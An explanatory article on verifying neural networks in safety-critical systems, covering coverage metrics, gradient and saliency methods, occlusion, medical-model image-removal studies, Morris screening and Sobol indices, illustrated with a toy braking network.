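# Stress testing and sensitivity analysis for verifying neural networks in safety-critical systems

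## What do stress tests and sensitivity analysis measure?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a neural network's output changes when its inputs change. A stress test puts the network, or the machine it is part of, under deliberately difficult conditions to find where it fails. Engineers use both on safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill someone or do serious damage. Examples include aircraft collision avoidance, automated driving and insulin delivery. The research is fairly young. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, searched six digital libraries for work on the subject and kept 83 papers, all published between 2011 and 2018.

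### A trained network as a function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers, using layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum, z, through an activation function. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns z when it is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, z). Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples well enough.

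Once training ends and its weights are fixed, a neural network is a mathematical function, y = f(x1, x2, ..., xn), though often a very large one, so the same inputs always give the same output. Zhang and Li point out that this holds only for networks trained offline, before they enter service. A network that keeps learning in operation needs checks that run alongside it.

A very small one is enough to compare methods on the same numbers:

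y = x1 + 3 max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)

The three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, are independent sensor signals scaled to run from 0 to 1, with every value in that range equally likely. The output y is a braking command in metres per second squared (m/s²), and a command above 3.9 m/s² counts as unsafe. The network has one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons. The first computes max(0, x1), which equals x1 because x1 is never negative. The second computes max(0, x2 + x3 − 1), which is zero unless x2 and x3 add up to more than 1. The output is the first neuron's value plus three times the second's.

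If x1 = 0.5 and x2 = x3 = 0.3, the last two signals add up to 0.6, the second neuron returns zero, and y = 0.5 m/s². If x2 and x3 both rise to 0.8, they add up to 1.6, the second neuron returns 0.6, and y = 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.3 m/s².

This example uses hand-picked weights to keep the arithmetic short. It also treats the inputs as independent for simplicity, though real sensors on one vehicle are exposed to the same road and weather conditions.

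### Input features and operating conditions

An input feature is one of the numbers that enter the network, such as x2 or the brightness of a single pixel. An operating condition is a circumstance in which the system works, such as fog, time of day, sensor noise or speed. Some conditions, like speed, may also be input features, but fog usually affects the network only by changing many features at once.

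*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early tool for testing neural networks, exposed an error in a network that steers a car. The network correctly turned left when given a road image, but turned right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same image. The error came from a change in lighting across the image rather than in any single pixel, so a test that varied one pixel at a time would be very unlikely to find it.

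A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed and assured it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a compact neural network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's submission to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included an ODD setting out the conditions in which it expected the network to operate. The FAA treats the model's outputs as intended behaviour for inputs inside the ODD and as unintended behaviour for inputs outside it. A test result therefore means little unless one knows whether the test input was inside the ODD.

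### Why ordinary software verification falls short

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers write down what the system must do, programmers turn each requirement into code, and testers verify the code against the requirement. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have run. Code that no test has run suggests that either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement.

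In a trained network, the chain breaks in the middle. The program that runs the network is a set of loops that multiply and add, and much the same loops could run a braking controller or a cat classifier. The weights, learned from the training data, determine the behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that people cannot interpret these numbers, which limits any direct trace from a requirement to its implementation. Even the toy formula above has this problem, since nothing in it corresponds to a rule that braking must not exceed 3.9 m/s².

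Without a specification, testers also lack correct answers to compare outputs against. For a new road image, someone has to decide what the steering angle should have been, and human labelling is slow and expensive. Pei and colleagues avoided labelling by comparing several networks built for the same task. If one turns left where the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This method cannot detect errors that all the networks share.

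Structural coverage is the least informative measure. Pei and colleagues found that a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test. The same input covered less than 10% of the neurons.

The usefulness of neuron coverage depends largely on what counts as exercising a neuron. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test case can give full coverage. Even if a neuron counts only when its output passes a threshold, high coverage can be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% neuron coverage. It adds that LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, reached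 100% with two inputs and still showed faulty behaviour afterwards. The braking network reaches full coverage with one input. At x2 = x3 = 0.8, both hidden neurons have positive outputs, but the tester has seen only a single harmless command of 2.3 m/s².

A deeper problem with counting neurons one by one is that it can miss errors caused by a combination of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that has one neuron for detecting noses and another for detecting red, and that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. They use this example to argue for higher coverage, but a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would together activate both neurons without testing the clown.

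Researchers have since proposed finer criteria. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another adapts modified condition/decision coverage, a strict criterion from conventional software testing. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several of these and notes that the most effective one may depend on the model and the task. The evidence that higher coverage goes with finding more faults is weak. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), various studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets. They did find a positive correlation when the tests included adversarial inputs, which an attacker or tester has deliberately altered to fool the network. Coverage may therefore reflect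 the presence of unusual inputs in a test set but give little guidance about ordinary ones.

How to measure coverage is still unsettled. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread, using their variances and covariances. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. Two tests that give a neuron the values +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more with values +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had suggested updating the score only when it rises, but then the final score depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if they run last. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues saw the score fall by up to 10.42% depending on order. The score also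 has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues accept that a coverage score can still guide a program that generates new tests. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks while increasing coverage, but it was also searching for disagreements between networks, so its results can't be credited to coverage alone. A coverage percentage is weak evidence that testing has been thorough enough, so the network's behaviour also has to be measured directly.

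### Sensitivity, stability and robustness

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, and stability as the extent to which the output stays the same. The FAA's working definition of sensitivity, the change in the output with respect to an input perturbation, is similar.

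The notes attached to these definitions distinguish two quantities that otherwise look the same. Stability concerns changes that are noise, and sensitivity concerns changes that are informative. The published note on sensitivity appears to contain an error. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which is the reverse of the definition just above it and should presumably read "more likely". The draft put to a vote the year before, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), describes sensitivity as responding when the change is informative and stability as not responding when the change is noise.

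On that reading, high sensitivity is not always a fault. Sensor signals change both when a pedestrian steps into the road and when a cheap sensor flickers, but only the pedestrian should cause a large change in the braking command. A controller that always returned 0.5 m/s² would be perfectly stable, but it would hit pedestrians because it ignores its inputs.

The measurement alone also cannot show which changes are informative, so someone who knows the task has to judge. The 2023 standard therefore has engineers compare the result of a sensitivity analysis with what they already expect of the system. A draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), gives examples from text analysis of small edits that call for different responses. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as a typist might, should not change the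 output. Adding a positive phrase to a review should make a sentiment classifier more confident that the review is positive, or at least not much less confident.

The 2025 draft also uses "sensitivity" to mean a system's ability to keep its outputs within a certain neighbourhood when the inputs vary. Under that definition, a more sensitive system would seem to be one whose outputs change less. The 2023 definition, under which a more sensitive system's outputs change more, is more natural. Anyone comparing test reports needs to know which definition the testers used.

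Unlike stability, robustness depends on a requirement, because it is the ability to maintain the required performance under varying conditions. If sensor noise makes a braking command vary by 0.1 m/s², the network is not perfectly stable, but the car may still stop where it should. It is more dangerous when a network's output stays steady as fog thickens but is wrong. The 2025 draft therefore has testers decide before they start whether the output should stay unchanged or may vary within a limit, if their chosen method depends on that decision.

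### Five questions about one network

A network's sensitivity can mean several things, and the methods for measuring them have little in common. The braking network illustrates the differences.

| Question | In the braking example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What matters here? | Starting from x2 = x3 = 0.8, which signal moves y most? | A rate of change at one point |
| What matters overall? | Across the whole range of all three signals, which contributes most to the variation in y? | A share of the output's variance |
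| What is the worst case? | Which signals push y highest, and does it pass 3.9? | An input, or a sequence of inputs, that fails |
| How often does it occur? | On what fraction of occasions does y pass 3.9? | A probability |
| What can engineers prove? | Does y stay at or below 3.9 for every input in a stated set? | A proof, a counterexample or no verdict |

Local sensitivity, in the first row, is measured around one input point and may be quite different at another. The 2023 standard makes the same point about robustness. If an engineer shows that a network still recognises a car when one photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees, that result guarantees nothing about any other photograph. Global sensitivity averages over the whole range of inputs, which can easily hide rare, dangerous inputs, so engineers must search for the worst case separately.

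Engineers can't tell from a worst case alone how often it will occur. For that they need the operational profile, which is the probability of each operating condition in real use. The braking network's uniform inputs are a kind of profile, but sensor readings on real roads are not spread that evenly.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Only formal verification can do that, by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. It may also find a counterexample or end without a verdict, and it becomes harder as networks grow. The 2025 draft presents statistical testing as a complement to formal verification because it can search across the whole input space and find counterexamples, though it cannot guarantee that there are none.

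As worded in the table, all five questions are about the formula. In a car, the network operates in a closed loop, where its output changes the system's state and therefore its own later inputs. For example, braking slows the car, so the next sensor readings come from a different place on the road. A large jump in y may be harmless in a closed loop, while a small error that repeats may cause harm.

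Engineers gather the answers to such questions into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A stress test or sensitivity result can support one step of that argument if it was obtained under conditions that match the conditions of use.

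## Which inputs drive the output at one operating point?

The most direct way to find out which inputs matter at a given point is to change each one slightly and measure how much the output changes. For a vanishingly small change, the rate at which the output y changes with an input x1, while the other inputs stay fixed, is the partial derivative ∂y/∂x1. The gradient is the list of these rates, one per input. It is the basic measure of local sensitivity, and most other local methods either build on it or are designed to avoid its limitations.

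### Computing and checking a gradient

Neural network software computes gradients by backpropagation, which is also used to train the networks. It runs the network forwards and stores the sum z that enters each neuron. It then works back from the output, multiplying the rates of change along each path to an input and adding up the products. Each weight contributes its own value as a factor, and each ReLU contributes 1 if its z was positive or 0 if it was negative. One backward pass gives the output's derivative with respect to every input, even for an image with a million pixels.

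At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = x3 = 0.3, the path from x1 in the braking network has only factors of 1, so ∂y/∂x1 = 1. The path from x2 runs through the second neuron, where z = 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. Its factors are therefore 1, 0 and 3, so ∂y/∂x2 = 0, and ∂y/∂x3 = 0 for the same reason. The gradient is (1, 0, 0), which suggests that only x1 matters.

But if x2 alone rises to 1, z rises to 0.3 and y goes from 0.5 to 1.4 m/s², a gain of 0.9. Raising x1 to 1 adds only 0.5. The gradient is still correct, because the output is flat in x2 until x2 reaches 0.7. From there it climbs by 3 m/s² per unit, but a derivative at 0.3 contains no information about that bend. At x2 = x3 = 0.8, beyond the bend, the gradient is (1, 3, 3), so x1 ranks last instead of first.

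Engineers can check a gradient without looking inside the network by taking finite differences. They run the network once with one input raised by a small step h and again with it lowered by h, then divide the difference between the two outputs by 2h. With h = 0.01, changing x1 gives (0.51 − 0.49)/0.02 = 1, and changing x2 gives 0, matching backpropagation. The check is slow for networks with many inputs because it takes two runs per input, but it can catch programming errors, such as a gradient that leaves out a preprocessing step.

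If the step size h is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference. If it is too large, the result averages different slopes. For example, raising x2 by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8, increases y by 0.3, an apparent slope of 0.6, although the true slope is 0 before the bend and 3 after it. Trying several step sizes helps because a result that changes with h may indicate a bend nearby.

Derivatives also depend on units. Suppose x1 is a closing speed between 0 and 40 m/s, which the software divides by 40 before feeding it to the network. The derivative with respect to the raw speed is 0.025 per m/s but about 0.007 per km/h, so changing the unit alone could lower the input's rank. Multiplying each derivative by its input's realistic range removes this dependence on units. Here the range is 40 m/s, or 144 km/h, and the product is 1 in either unit.

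The range needs to be realistic because sensors can often report a wider range of values than they do in use. If, around the point x2 = x3 = 0.8, x1 varied by 0.8 in service and x2 by only 0.1, then x1 would score 0.8 and x2 would score 0.3, even though x2 has three times the derivative. Scaling doesn't help at x2 = x3 = 0.3, where the derivative for x2 is zero, so x2 scores zero whatever its range.

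### Saliency maps, integrated gradients and occlusion

If the input is an image, the gradient has an entry for every pixel, and engineers can plot it as a saliency map. Bright areas mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's score for a given class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a coarse grid of detected features. Guided backpropagation sets negative entries to zero as it works back through each ReLU, which tends to give cleaner pictures.

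Integrated gradients use slopes from more than one point. The analyst picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages each derivative along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they divide the whole change in output among the inputs. An input with the same value in x and x′ scores zero, however much the network depends on it.

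For the braking network at (0.5, 0.8, 0.8) with a baseline of all zeros, the second neuron switches on when 1.6α passes 1, so it is on for the last 37.5% of the line. The scores for x2 and x3 are each 0.8 × 3 × 0.375 = 0.9, and the score for x1 is 0.5. The three scores add up to the full 2.3 m/s².

Occlusion measures how much the output changes when the tester covers part of the input or sets one signal to a neutral value. It needs no derivatives, but it assumes that the replacement really is neutral.

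| Method | Scores for x1, x2, x3 at (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) | Scores at (0.5, 0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 2.4, 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all 1 | −0.5, −1.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Occlusion, one signal set to 0 (fall in y) | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1.8, 1.8 |

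Whether x2 appears to matter at the first point depends on the baseline. The line from all zeros never reaches the bend, so x2 appears not to matter. The line from all ones starts beyond the bend, and x2 gets three times the score of x1. Both baselines are valid, so an integrated-gradients result is hard to interpret without knowing which one the analyst chose.

Occlusion can misstate the effects of inputs that act together. At the second point, setting either x2 or x3 to zero lowers y by 1.8, but setting both to zero still lowers it by only 1.8. Adding up the separate effects would count the same braking twice. Sobol indices, which are global measures, account for such joint effects explicitly.

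### Does the map depend on the network at all?

Saliency maps often look convincing because they highlight the object in the picture, but an edge detector does the same without using any information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps change when the network does. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In a separate test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

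Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if one ignored the signs of the scores. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

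An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and Goodfellow (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had also discarded those signs. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected to this in their reply, *A Note About*, and also objected that the analysis counted pixels whose score was bound to be zero. Nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero for any network, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left them out, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers. They added that this did not show integrated gradients to be trustworthy.

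Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the choice of task in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. When a picture contains only a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it because nothing else is there. So they built tasks where the right map was known. In one, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while untrained networks' maps highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

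A method may also pass the weight randomisation test without deserving to. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that pure noise scores very well, since two unrelated noise maps are about as dissimilar as maps can be. It also shows that features strongly active in the lower, trained layers tend to keep dominating the output after the top layers are randomised, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. In the paper's occlusion tests, guided backpropagation identified influential regions better than the plain gradient did, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation. The paper recommends using the weight test only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass.

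*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repaired versions of the weight-randomisation test. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. The second measures how much more disordered a map becomes when all the network's weights are randomised. The paper used the second version to compare ten methods across four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

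None of these critics disputes that a map cannot explain the network if it stays the same when the weights change. The test is useful for rejecting a method that produces such maps on the task at hand. I would put little trust in a pass, since noise passes too.

### The trouble with removing an input

Covering part of a road scene with a black square creates an image that a camera wouldn't normally produce and that the network was probably not trained on. If the output changes, the tester can't tell whether the network relied on what the square covered or reacted to the square itself. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own occlusion tests and add that different replacements for the covered pixels give different measurements.

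One remedy is to use a more realistic replacement. Binder and colleagues replaced each region with the matching patch from a blurred copy of the image, which removes texture but keeps the colours. For a sensor signal, the tester can substitute a value recorded at another time under similar conditions. Setting x2 to zero is already realistic if the sensor reads zero when it fails, since that fault may well occur on the road.

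Another remedy is to retrain without the input. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies a test of this kind, remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues had proposed. The test deletes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from the training images, then trains a new classifier on what is left. If the map found the important pixels, the new classifier should do much worse. Missing pixels are not unfamiliar to this classifier, because it was trained on images that lacked them.

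Retraining measures how much information an input adds to the data, but it produces a network with different weights from the one being certified. Suppose x2 and x3 always carried the same reading in the training data. A braking network retrained without x2 could do just as well using x3 alone. The tester might then conclude that x2 is unimportant, even though the network in the car would still brake too weakly if x2 failed.

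### Medical models without their images

Removing an input can also expose a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six multimodal models, which accept both text and images, on medical questions. Their main tests used multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, each with a short case description and at least one image. They removed the images and asked again. Many cases can be solved from the description alone, so they also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. For 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that made a different option correct.

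| Accuracy (%) | NEJM, with / without image | JAMA, with / without image | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without image | 40 questions, original / swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 | 83.3 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 | 80.8 / 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 | 76.7 / 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 | 71.7 / 37.5 |
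| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 | 36.7 / 41.7 |

A doctor could also answer many of the JAMA questions from the text, so the small drops there are not strong evidence against the models. The results on the 175 image-dependent questions are more troubling. Random guessing would score 20%, yet four of the five models in the table scored between 33% and 38% without the image. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised published questions or learned which answers tend to be correct. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the safest behaviour of the five.

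The results of replacing the wrong options support the idea that the models were exploiting the answer choices. When Gu and colleagues substituted irrelevant options for all four wrong ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, which is consistent with the wrong options being easier to rule out.

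Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's text-only accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, or ten questions out of 175. Gu and colleagues interpret this drop as reliance on answer position. With the image present, the same shuffling raised its score by eight questions, which they attribute partly to chance.

The image swap also shows more use of the image than Gu and colleagues' word "collapse" suggests. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one, so its two scores could total at most 100%. GPT-5's scores total 135%, so it must have used the image on at least a third of the questions, assuming the scoring used the new correct answers, as the description of the test implies. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the replacement images may have been harder to read.

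Newer models show much the same pattern. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described images they had not been given. That percentage somewhat overstates the evidence, because it includes answers a model would get right by random guessing. A small text-only model gives stronger evidence. After training on a chest X-ray benchmark's public questions with the images removed, it beat the leading multimodal models on held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

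Asadi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. So the result of a removal test depends on the wording of the question as well as on how the model uses images.

Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids much of this difficulty. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, audited eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One swap used an X-ray with the same correct answer, so a sound system should have kept its answer, and the other used an X-ray with the opposite correct answer. One system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to everything. Four others clearly used the image, but even they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the correct answer was reversed, and they changed 18% to 26% when it stayed the same.

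The same audit shows that simply removing an input can be misleading. Under the reversed swap, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B changed similar shares of their correct answers, 54% and 48%. Removing the image would have suggested that only Gemma relied on it, because Gemma then declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers.

On *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, however, adding patients' images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, from text-only scores of 23 to 35. These models can evidently make good use of images when the text is not enough, but high accuracy on an older benchmark is poor evidence that they used the images in that benchmark.

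### What a verifier can conclude

If changing an irrelevant input changes the output, the verifier has found a real, reproducible dependence. It is a defect to investigate, though it may not be dangerous. The effect may be too small to matter, or the input may stand in for something relevant, as a timestamp might for darkness. But if an X-ray classifier responds to marks left by a particular scanner, it may be less accurate at another hospital.

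Finding no such dependence is much weaker evidence, because without a proved bound the result covers only the changes the verifier tried. A ranking of inputs that matches expectations has the same limitation, and it also doesn't show that the output is correct. A designer might well expect x1 to dominate the braking network at (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), and the gradient would confirm it. But with all three signals at 1, the same network commands 4 m/s², above the 3.9 limit.

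## Which inputs matter across the whole operating range?

An engineer can look beyond a single point by sweeping each input across its full range while holding the others fixed. Suppose the engineer does this to the braking network, starting with all three signals at zero. Sweeping x1 raises the command y from 0 to 1 m/s². Sweeping x2 or x3 alone changes nothing, because x2 + x3 never gets above 1. Raising x2 and x3 to 1 together increases y by 3 m/s², but the separate sweeps miss this effect and make it look as if only x1 matters.

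This is an interaction, meaning that changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. One-at-a-time testing misses interactions because it never moves two inputs at once. Its ranking of the inputs also depends on the starting point, as a gradient's does. When the same sweeps start from the centre of the range, with every signal at 0.5, sweeping x1 changes y by 1 m/s², and sweeping x2 or x3 changes it by 1.5 m/s².

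Varying one input at a time leaves a larger share of the input space untested as inputs are added. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain this geometrically in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If three inputs form a cube and each is varied alone from the centre to its limits, every test point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere takes up about half the volume, and the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, stay untested. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

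One-at-a-time analysis is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas, and 42% of the sensitivity analyses they could classify varied one factor at a time. This method is adequate only for linear models, whose slopes are the same everywhere, and just 7% of the models were clearly linear. The review covered scientific models in general, but networks with ReLUs are almost always nonlinear.

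### Morris screening

Morris screening still moves one input at a time, but from many starting points spread over the range. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), it is the most widely used screening method, meaning a cheap first pass that picks out the inputs that hardly matter. Its basic quantity is the elementary effect, a finite difference with a large step Δ:

EEᵢ = [f(x1, ..., xᵢ + Δ, ..., x_d) − f(x1, ..., xᵢ, ..., x_d)] / Δ

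Suppose each signal in the braking network can take the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the step Δ is 2/3. The tester picks a random start, say (0, 1/3, 2/3), where y = 0. Raising x2 to 1 gives y = 2, an effect of 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3. Raising x1 to 2/3 then gives y = 2.67, an effect of 1. Lowering x3 to 0 reduces y to 0.67, which is also an effect of 3 because the change in y and the step are both negative. Those four runs give one effect per input. The tester repeats the walk from other random starts. With d inputs, r walks take r(d + 1) runs, so ten walks with 50 inputs would take 510.

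The tester then calculates two numbers for each input. The mean absolute effect, μ*, measures the input's overall influence. Without absolute values, the effects of an input that raises the output in one region and lowers it in another could average out to zero. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the effect varies across the operating range.

Across all possible starting points on this grid, x1 has μ* = 1 and σ = 0 because its effect is the same everywhere. The effects of x2 and x3 are 0, 1.5 or 3 depending on the starting point, so each has μ* = 1.5 and σ of about 1.3. The high σ for x2 means that its effect varies, but we can't tell from σ whether this is due to an interaction with x3 or a nonlinear response to x2 itself.

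If an input has a μ* close to zero, engineers can usually fix it at a typical value and leave it out of analyses that need more computation. But Morris screening doesn't give each input's share of the variation in the output.

### Splitting the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do give shares. They divide up the output's variance, which is its average squared distance from its mean. The method starts by writing the network as a constant plus a piece for each input, a piece for each pair, and so on:

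f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + ... + f₁₂...d(x1, ..., x_d)

The constant f₀ is the mean output. The piece fᵢ is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, minus f₀. The piece fᵢⱼ is the average output at given values of xᵢ and xⱼ, minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ, so it includes only what the two inputs add jointly, beyond their separate effects. If the inputs are independent, the product of any two different pieces averages to zero. Squaring the sum and averaging therefore leaves no cross terms, and the variances of the pieces add up to the variance of the output.

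For the braking network, the mean of y is 1. The piece for x2, f₂, is the average of y with x2 held fixed, minus that mean. The second neuron is on only when x3 is greater than 1 − x2. Over that interval, which has length x2, its output rises linearly from 0 to x2, so its average over all values of x3 is x2²/2. The output layer multiplies that by 3, and x1 adds 0.5 on average. Subtracting the mean gives f₂ = (3x2² − 1)/2. Since x2² has variance 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, f₂ has variance 9/4 × 4/45 = 1/5.

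The output variance is the sum of the two neurons' contributions. The first contributes 1/12. The second has mean 1/6 and mean square 1/12, so its variance is 1/12 − 1/36 = 1/18. Its weight of 3 multiplies that variance by 9, so it contributes 1/2. The output variance is therefore 1/12 + 1/2 = 7/12.

| Piece | Formula | Variance | Share of 7/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | x1 − 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/7 (14%) |
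| x2 alone | (3x2² − 1)/2 | 1/5 | 12/35 (34%) |
| x3 alone | (3x3² − 1)/2 | 1/5 | 12/35 (34%) |
| x2 and x3 together | What remains | 1/10 | 6/35 (17%) |

The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share due to that input alone. The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

STᵢ = E[Var(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(y)

The first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if we fixed xᵢ. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if we fixed every other input. An input with a total index near zero is safe to ignore if only variance matters. A low first-order index is not enough to justify ignoring an input, because the input may act through interactions.

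| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Morris mean absolute effect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First-order Sobol index | 1/7 = 0.14 | 12/35 = 0.34 | 12/35 = 0.34 |
| Total Sobol index | 1/7 = 0.14 | 18/35 = 0.51 | 18/35 = 0.51 |

Input x1 ranks last across the whole operating range, although it ranked first by gradient at (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). Both results are correct. The total indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction between x2 and x3 is counted in the total index of each.

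### Estimating the indices from runs

Nobody can work out these averages by hand for a large network, so analysts estimate them by sampling. They draw two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and d columns. For each input i they make a further table, ABᵢ, by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B. They then run the network on every row of every table and calculate

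Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σⱼ f(B)ⱼ [f(ABᵢ)ⱼ − f(A)ⱼ] / Var(y)

STᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σⱼ [f(A)ⱼ − f(ABᵢ)ⱼ]² / Var(y)

where j counts the rows. Matching rows of B and ABᵢ have only xᵢ in common, so any tendency for their outputs to rise and fall together must come from xᵢ alone. Matching rows of A and ABᵢ differ only in xᵢ, so the difference between their outputs measures everything that xᵢ does, including its interactions.

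Suppose one row of A is (0.5, 0.3, 0.8), where y = 0.8, and the matching row of B is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). Replacing x2 in the first row with its value from B gives (0.5, 0.9, 0.8), where y = 2.6. Half the squared difference between the two outputs is 1.62. Over many rows, this half squared difference averages 0.3, and dividing that average by the variance of y, 7/12, gives a total index of 18/35 for x2.

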